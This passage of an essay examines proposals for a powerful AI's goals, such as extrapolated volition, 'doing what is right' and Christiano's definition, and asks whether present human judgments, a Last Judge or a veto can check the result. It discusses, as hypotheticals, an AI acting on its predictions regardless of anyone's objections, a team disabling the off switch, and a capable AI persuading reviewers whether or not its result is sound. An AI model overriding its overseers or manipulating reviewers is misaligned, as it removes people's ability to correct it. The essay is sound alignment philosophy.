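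Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, suggested a definition that would make such a review harder. The AI's goal would be whatever a particular human brain would write down after working with an imaginary computer of unlimited power. We could define this answer mathematically without being able to calculate it, and the AI would act on its best guesses about it. The person's present judgments are part of the input, since they are in the brain. People could still review particular plans, but nobody could read the complete answer and approve it.

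### An AI that does what is right

An AI following extrapolated volition would try to find out what people would want. Bostrom also considered telling an AI simply to do what is morally right. If there are moral truths, a machine that reasons better than we do in every other area may also be better at discovering them. Human judgments would then help the AI understand what we mean by "right", but it would not have to follow them.

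An AI that does what is morally right might be terrible for us. If only total pleasure matters, the AI might dismantle humanity to build whatever feels the most pleasure per gram. Bostrom therefore suggested a milder rule, under which the AI does what our extrapolated volition prefers among the morally permissible acts. This gives people more of what they want, but the AI still decides what is permissible, and the rule doesn't help if morality forbids everything we care about.

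Yudkowsky's *The Moral Void* (2008) raises this worry with a thought experiment. Suppose you believe that morality is written into the universe, and you find the stone tablet where it is written. It says "Pain Is Good". Yudkowsky asks what you would have liked the tablet to say, and why you should not just do that. He also asks why you should "even listen" to an external morality that tells you to kill people.

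Yudkowsky thinks that people give up their moral reactions too easily when an authority tells them to. In 1966 the Israeli psychologist Georges Tamarin asked 1,066 schoolchildren about the biblical story in which Joshua's army kills every man, woman and child in Jericho. Two thirds approved. Another 168 children heard the same story about a General Lin in ancient China, and 7 per cent approved. The children were able to condemn a massacre, but many did not when the story came from scripture. Yudkowsky worries that people would react in the same way to a philosophical argument, which the experiment does not show.

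One reader commented on the post that he would not rebel against the tablet. He would conclude that his intuition about pain was wrong and try to ignore it, because the word "morality" means something to be followed. He added that a psychopath could also write a tablet to suit his own intuitions. This reader is right that if we *know* the tablet states the moral truth, we can't consistently say that obeying it would be wrong. But we would first have to learn that it states the moral truth, and its recommending pain is a strong reason to doubt that it does. Yudkowsky makes a similar point in *Could Anything Be Right?*, where he asks what would make a rule moral if no human could ever find it, or any argument for it, appealing.

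He applies this independence of mind to extrapolated volition too. In 2004 he wrote that its result would have "no moral authority" and that he would be under no obligation to change his opinions to match it. Fred may still think the result is wrong, but once the AI is running, his opinion can affect what it does only as much as the procedure allows.

### Distrusting intuitions and using them

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, recommend extrapolation because they think every simpler goal would fail. They imagine a genie that will enforce one moral theory throughout the universe, exactly as stated and forever. If we give it hedonistic utilitarianism, it fills the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating the most pleasant possible experience. If we tell it to minimise human suffering, it painlessly kills everyone. If we tell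 it to satisfy our desires, it may rewire us to want only to lie on the ground. They say our dislike of the first world suggests that we value more than pleasure.

Muehlhauser and Helm then report evidence that we understand our own values badly. In one experiment, men chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The researchers sometimes handed them the other photograph by sleight of hand, and most of the men did not notice and explained why they preferred the face they had just rejected. Other studies found that smelling fresh bread or feeling clean affects people's moral judgments. They also cite Greene's work to suggest that moral rules may often be excuses for emotional reactions.

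We can consistently reject hedonism because of our reactions and still doubt how reliable those reactions are, since even unreliable reactions can detect a large difference. The smell of bread may make us judge someone a little more kindly, but it will hardly make us welcome a universe of identical tiny minds. Muehlhauser and Helm also use the reactions mainly as evidence of what we want, not of what is morally true, and it is less surprising that our reactions would be evidence of what we want.

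Muehlhauser and Helm want the AI to follow the values we would have in reflective equilibrium, a term they take from Rawls. They hope these values will be simpler than our present ones and less the product of evolutionary accident. But suppose the extrapolation shows that after enough reflection we would care only about pleasure. Our dislike of the world of tiny minds counted against hedonism when a philosopher proposed it. Muehlhauser and Helm don't say whether it would still count if the extrapolation produced the same theory, and they don't assign anyone to review the result.

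By contrast, *A pluralist perspective on AI Alignment*, an essay on an online forum, proposes using intuitions throughout. The people who train AIs would each use reflective equilibrium to work out their own values, and no single result would govern everyone. One person's mistake in reasoning would then do less damage, but the AIs would also inherit their users' prejudices more directly.

| Proposal | Present judgments as input | In the design | As a check on the result |
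|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolated volition with a Last Judge | Everyone's | The programmers' | One person's yes or no |
| Extrapolated volition with a contributors' vote | Everyone's | The programmers' | None, since only extrapolated judgments count |
| Christiano's definition | One person's | The designers' | No review of the complete answer |
| Muehlhauser and Helm | Those of the people extrapolated | Reactions to simpler theories | None proposed |
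| Doing what is right | Only as a guide to what "right" means | Trust in the AI's moral reasoning | None, unless people must ratify the result |
| *A pluralist perspective* | Each user's | A preference for many AIs over one | Intuitions about further cases |

The entries that lack a check lack it for different reasons. Muehlhauser and Helm do not raise the matter. Bostrom's proposal that the AI do what is right does not exclude present judgments in principle, because adding ratification to it would give them a veto. Yudkowsky raises the matter repeatedly and is willing to have a check, but he worries that people in power would misuse it and that a decent person might veto a better world. Only the reader who would obey the stone tablet says outright that he would set his own judgment aside whatever the tablet said, and he assumes that he already knows the tablet is right.

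## Whether ignoring present judgments commits extrapolation to the same position

Without an added review, an AI built on Muehlhauser and Helm's proposal would start from everyone's present moral judgments, predict what people would want after ideal reflection, and act on the prediction regardless of what anyone alive thought of it. Its designers would be refusing to let present judgments count against the result, much as Hare and Singer refused to let them count against a theory.

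The designers might think, like Singer, that such judgments are poor evidence, or they might think them good evidence but not trust anyone with the power to act on them. A country can forbid its president to cancel elections without assuming that presidents are always wrong about who ought to win. Yudkowsky hesitated over a Last Judge partly because he worried about power and partly because, like Singer, he worried about how far to trust moral reactions, in this case the Judge's. An advocate of extrapolation therefore shares Hare and Singer's position only if she denies that a present judgment is evidence about the result.

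### Agreement after ideal reflection

Hare complained that Rawls made moral truth depend on whether Rawls and his readers agreed. The advocate of extrapolation can reply that her view doesn't depend on what anyone agrees on now. Even if everyone alive thought slavery just, the AI might still predict that they would all condemn it if they knew more and had thought longer, so nobody could cite his friends' approval as proof that he was right.

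Hare also objected to letting opinion decide what is right at all. This objection applies to an advocate of extrapolation only if she claims that the predicted agreement makes something right. If she offers extrapolation only as a fair way to decide what a powerful machine should do, as Yudkowsky did in 2004, she has made no claim about moral truth. If she believes in independent moral truths that people would discover after enough reflection, their predicted agreement is evidence of those truths and doesn't create them.

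The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines a view of this kind, which he calls idealizing subjectivism, in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021). It holds that something is valuable relative to a person if, and because, that person would value it after some process of idealisation, such as learning all the relevant facts. The word "because" distinguishes this view from belief in independent values. Someone who believes in independent values may agree that ideal reflection would lead us to them, but would say that we would value those things because they are valuable.

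Arbital defends a version that makes moral truth less changeable by identifying what a speaker means by "right" with what that speaker's present mind would want after extrapolation. If a drug made everyone want to commit murder, murder would still be wrong in today's sense of the word, because our minds before the drug fix that sense. So moral truth does not change whenever opinion does, but it still depends on the minds we happen to start with. Arbital admits that different people probably do not all have the same moral question in mind. Ada and Ben, who disagreed about taxing the inventor, might still disagree after endless reflection. Each would then be right in his or her own sense of "just", which is the relativism that Singer found in Rawls.

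Idealising people also doesn't show why anyone should defer to their idealised selves. Dworkin's poker player was not bound by an agreement he would have made but never did. Carlsmith likewise writes, "Your counterfactual self does not bind you." He describes a friend who was distressed to think that his idealised self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith thought the friend could simply reject that self. If the friend would become like Voldemort under conditions he had considered ideal, that is one more fact about him, and he still has to decide how to respond to it.

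### What extrapolation inherits

Extrapolation corrects some mistakes by giving people more information, more time and greater consistency. In one of Carlsmith's examples, Alfred wants his new puppy, Doggo, to be happy, but Doggo is a simple robot without consciousness. If Alfred knew this, he would stop caring about Doggo in the way he does now.

However, an evolved preference need not depend on a false belief. Suppose Fred cares far more about his own people than about foreigners. He learns everything about the foreigners, including that they suffer just as his own people do, and still cares less about them. He is also consistent, because he thinks it is permissible for foreigners to favour their own people too. His partiality therefore doesn't change with more facts and more logic.

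If a shop scale reads 5 per cent heavy, its readings will be wrong however carefully the shopkeeper uses it. Averaging a thousand weighings removes random errors but leaves the 5 per cent. If he weighs two parcels separately and then together, the figures will add up, because they are all too high in the same proportion. Sharon Street made a similar point about reflection, arguing that we can assess one value only by relying on others with the same history.

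An advocate of extrapolation who dismisses our horror at a result as a leftover from evolution has to explain why we should trust the values that produced the result, since the AI derived them from the same source. She could say that reason corrects those values, as de Lazari-Radek and Singer say of universal benevolence, but she would then need a separate defense of her view about which values reason supports.

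Yudkowsky also answers worries about origins by pointing out that every moral statement came from a human brain and has a physical explanation, which he says does not devalue any of them. He is right that having a cause does not by itself discredit a belief. Singer must also claim that the cause would have produced the belief whether or not it was true. But if Yudkowsky's answer protects the extrapolated values, it also protects our present horror.

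The advocate might reply that the AI is looking for what people want, not moral truth. In that case, the origins of a desire hardly matter. A man who likes sugar because his ancestors needed calories really does like sugar. By the same reasoning, he really does dislike the future that the AI has planned for him, however he came by that dislike. If the AI is looking for moral truth instead, evolved origins cast doubt on the extrapolated values as well as on present judgments. Either way, evolution gives the advocate no good reason to ignore present judgments.

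She can still discount a reaction that depends on a mistake, such as Fred's request for the wrong box. But she has to find the mistake in each case, just as Singer has to debunk each kind of judgment separately.

### What supports the procedure

Hare replaced the judgments he rejected with the logic of moral words, and Singer replaced them with Sidgwick's axioms. Both foundations are open to doubt, but each lets its defender reply to McCloskey that his conviction about the sheriff conflicts with something better supported. An advocate of unchecked extrapolation has only her procedure, and she needs a reason to choose one version of it over the others, because people can idealise themselves in many ways. They can learn facts or read novels in a different order, give more or less weight to simplicity, and argue under different rules.

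Carlsmith doubts that the facts can settle which extrapolation procedure to use. He finds full information the most appealing standard, because someone who had it would know everything about the world. But it would not settle what a person should do when two things they value for their own sake conflict. Nor would it show why we should trust what people think when they are calm more than what they think when they are impassioned. Carlsmith cites the philosopher David Enoch for a contrast with telling the time. We can compare judges of the time by their accuracy, because the time does not depend on them. If nothing is valuable independently of the procedure, we cannot compare procedures in this way.

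The advocate might let the idealised people choose the procedure, but they may approve of almost any procedure that produced them. Carlsmith points out that if he can brainwash you into caring only about paperclips, he can probably also make you regard the brainwashing as enlightenment. He concludes that self-ratification is too easy to get. A forum post called *The proposal to add a “Last Judge” to an AI* describes a mind called Dave, who approves of a procedure if and only if it produces Dave. Designers who require the result to approve of the procedure will favour minds like Dave and exclude any mind that understands the procedure's flaws.

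That leaves our present attitudes. We might use a procedure because we trust it now, and Yudkowsky seems to accept something like this when he says that extrapolation must "climb the mountain of your volition from the foothills of your current self". But then our present judgments about how to reflect have authority, and Carlsmith asks why these should outrank our judgments about what matters. Someone may endorse a way of reflecting and then learn that it would make him give up a value he cherishes. He can reasonably take this as a sign that the way of reflecting is flawed.

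So the advocate cannot base her procedure on present judgments and also hold that they are no evidence. If she does so anyway, she accepts Hare and Singer's denial without the logic or the axioms they used to support it. She could borrow that support, for instance by using Hare's argument to defend an AI that added up everyone's fully informed preferences, but she would then have to answer Nagel's objections to that argument. Yudkowsky thought that if some chain of moral logic were so self-evident that every open-minded person had to follow it, the extrapolation would arrive at it without help, though he did not expect this to happen.

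Dale Dorsey, a philosopher at the University of Kansas, has argued in a talk that subjectivism itself requires us to idealise people's attitudes, though not in the way most subjectivists think. If he is right, a subjectivist would not need an independent standard to justify idealising, but the advocate would still have to choose the correct form of idealisation.

### What a shocking result reveals

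Suppose a procedure has a 10 per cent chance of being faulty, perhaps because the programmers have misdescribed what it is to "know more", and a faulty procedure gives a shocking result half the time. How much we learn from a shocking result then depends on how often a sound procedure would also give one. The table covers a thousand hypothetical procedures, of which 100 are faulty and 900 sound.

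| How often a sound procedure shocks us | Shocking results from faulty procedures | Shocking results from sound procedures | Chance of a fault after a shock | Chance of a fault if nobody is shocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 50 | 45 | 53 per cent | 6 per cent |
| 40 per cent | 50 | 360 | 12 per cent | 8 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 50 | 450 | 10 per cent | 10 per cent |
| 100 per cent | 50 | 900 | 5 per cent | 100 per cent |

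If sound procedures rarely shock us, a shocking result raises the chance that the procedure is faulty from 10 to 53 per cent, and nobody should go ahead without finding out more. If sound procedures shock us 40 per cent of the time, the chance rises only to 12 per cent. So the more moral change an advocate expects, the weaker a shocking result is as evidence of a fault. But someone who gives the shock no weight must put the chance of a fault at 10 per cent even if the AI proposes to kill everyone painlessly.

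The last row follows from reading Yudkowsky literally when he writes that something in a good future is "guaranteed" to horrify us. Horror would then be mildly reassuring, and a result that horrified nobody would have to be faulty. He presumably meant that some part of a good future would horrify us, not that the whole would. The figures therefore must refer to a particular kind of shock, and a massacre belongs in a different row from an unfamiliar kind of marriage.

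The advocate also can't choose her row freely. To believe that a sound procedure would shock us 40 per cent of the time, she must think that our present judgments are badly wrong about a great deal. But the AI starts from those judgments, and the worse they are, the more likely a bad result is. If she therefore raises the chance of a fault from 10 per cent to 30, a shock raises it further, to 35 per cent. Her low opinion of our judgments makes our shock weaker evidence of a fault, but it also gives her more reason to expect one in the first place.

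### Moral progress and other replies

Her best-known reply is that a veto would have prevented moral progress. If someone in 1800 had shown Americans a future without slavery, many of those with the power to block it would have done so. This is a serious objection to giving the veto to whoever is in power. It is weaker against a review by everyone whose judgments the AI uses, because those people would have included the slaves.

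The reply also relies on a present judgment. We call abolition progress because we are sure that slavery is wrong, and someone who gave our judgments no weight could say only that opinions had changed. Arbital tries to define progress without assuming where it leads, by counting a change of moral view as progress if it comes from learning facts, considering more arguments or understanding ourselves better. This definition is plausible partly because it seems to fit cases like abolition. If people who learned more and argued longer had kept going back to supporting slavery, we would have doubted the definition.

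Present people might also endorse the procedure itself and agree to accept whatever result it produces. Arbital uses the example of two scientists whose figures for the mass of an electron differ by a factor of a million. Neither wants an AI to be given the other's figure, but both can agree to give it the rules of evidence and let it work out the mass. According to Arbital, they can agree more easily before they know the answer.

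Such an agreement does give people a reason to accept results they dislike. If Ada and Ben both accept a procedure and it favours Ada's tax, Ben can't fairly demand to overrule it just because he lost. But this is a reason not to let one side overrule the other, so it has little force if the result horrifies everyone, including Ada. If the scientists' AI output the result that an electron weighs more than a bus, they would look for the mistake rather than feel bound by their agreement.

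A shocking result might come with reasons that people can examine. Suppose that, among the 410 shocking results in the second row of the table, the AI's explanation persuades the reviewers in 80 per cent of the sound cases and 20 per cent of the faulty ones. The chance of a fault then rises from 12 per cent to 36 where they remain shocked, and falls to 3 per cent where they are persuaded. So reasons help a good deal, provided that faulty results are harder to defend than sound ones. If a very capable AI can persuade people 80 per cent of the time whether or not the result is sound, the chance of a fault stays at 12 per cent whatever the reviewers conclude.

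Carlsmith describes a case of persuasion that is hard to assess, a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns altruists into egoists. Afterwards its readers think it has opened their eyes. An altruist who knows this in advance may reasonably refuse to let the novel decide what he values, even though he can predict that he would approve after reading it. Yudkowsky opposed showing people the AI's reasoning for a different reason. He thought it would harm them, because they should work out their own philosophies. But if nobody sees the reasoning, the advocate of extrapolation cannot appeal to it when people object to the result.

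The reply that best reconciles the two sides is that a veto can delay a result without permanently rejecting it. In the second row, stopping every shocking result holds up 360 sound procedures to catch 50 faulty ones, or 7.2 sound procedures for each faulty one. This is worthwhile if letting a faulty result through does more than 7.2 times as much harm as holding up a sound one. That condition is easy to meet if a stop means a year of further checking and a faulty result would be permanent, but it may not be if a stop means losing a good future forever.

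Yudkowsky originally proposed a similar rule for our distant descendants, that their objections should count for more than their positive demands. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our far-future selves would attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons we cannot understand. He thought this would be no reason to make people fill their lives with cheesecake, but would probably be a reason to stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have. It is hard to see why an objection from people alive now should count for less than one from descendants we can't understand.

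### Designs that keep a check

A Last Judge who is an ordinary living person avoids Hare and Singer's position, because his present judgment can count against the result. But his prejudices count too, and whoever chooses him gains some influence over the future. A team might also disable the off switch. *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* describes a sensible team that does this after the switch keeps stopping the launch, because they suspect that it is broken and fear that a rival is about to launch something terrible.

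Giving the veto to an extrapolated person doesn't solve the problem. The same post describes programmers who want to extrapolate a man called Steve but have a mistaken idea of what a human mind is, so the AI extrapolates something that depends on Steve's neurons but is not quite Steve. This new mind understands the error, but it also knows that it does not come from a human being. It feels uncomfortable about interfering in a human project and lets a disastrous plan go ahead. The post adds that the real Steve might not have stopped the plan either, because he does not understand what is wrong with it. A living judge therefore needs to see what the AI would do, since he may find nothing wrong with a description of its goal.

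Programmers could also test the procedure before asking it anything important. Yudkowsky mentions a general safety rule that people should trust nothing until they see that it works better than they do. To apply this rule to moral questions, the programmers would have to compare the procedure's answers with answers they are already confident of, such as that people should not be killed at random. Their present judgments would then count as evidence, although the programmers would not need a veto over the final result. They might still miss a fault that appears only in questions they did not think to ask.

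A commenter on Carlsmith's essay suggested extrapolating in small steps, with each version of a person approving the next. Carlsmith thought this reasonable. Present judgments would decide the first step, and nobody would have to judge a mind vastly different from his own. But if each step has a 1 per cent chance of introducing an unnoticed mistake, there is about a 40 per cent chance of at least one such mistake after 50 steps. The person who took the first step could keep a veto over the last, but by then he might not understand what he was judging.

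Carlsmith prefers to treat idealised selves as advisers. He imagines a ghostly copy of himself that can visit any place or time and has unlimited patience. He trusts it a great deal, partly because it is not much cleverer than he is. He then imagines the ghost copying itself, creating new minds and building a civilisation that reports back on what it values. At first he is strongly inclined to defer to the ghosts, but he becomes less confident as they grow harder to understand. He would still consider it a mistake to spend his life eating bricks, because hardly any version of himself would want that after reflection.

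This gives extrapolated judgments considerable weight without letting them override present ones, but it provides no procedure for deciding between them when they conflict. One person can decide case by case how far to trust his extrapolated judgments, but the designers of a powerful AI have to tell it what to do when its advice horrifies the people it is advising. If they tell it to wait, people with ordinary prejudices will decide what happens next, which extrapolation was supposed to prevent.
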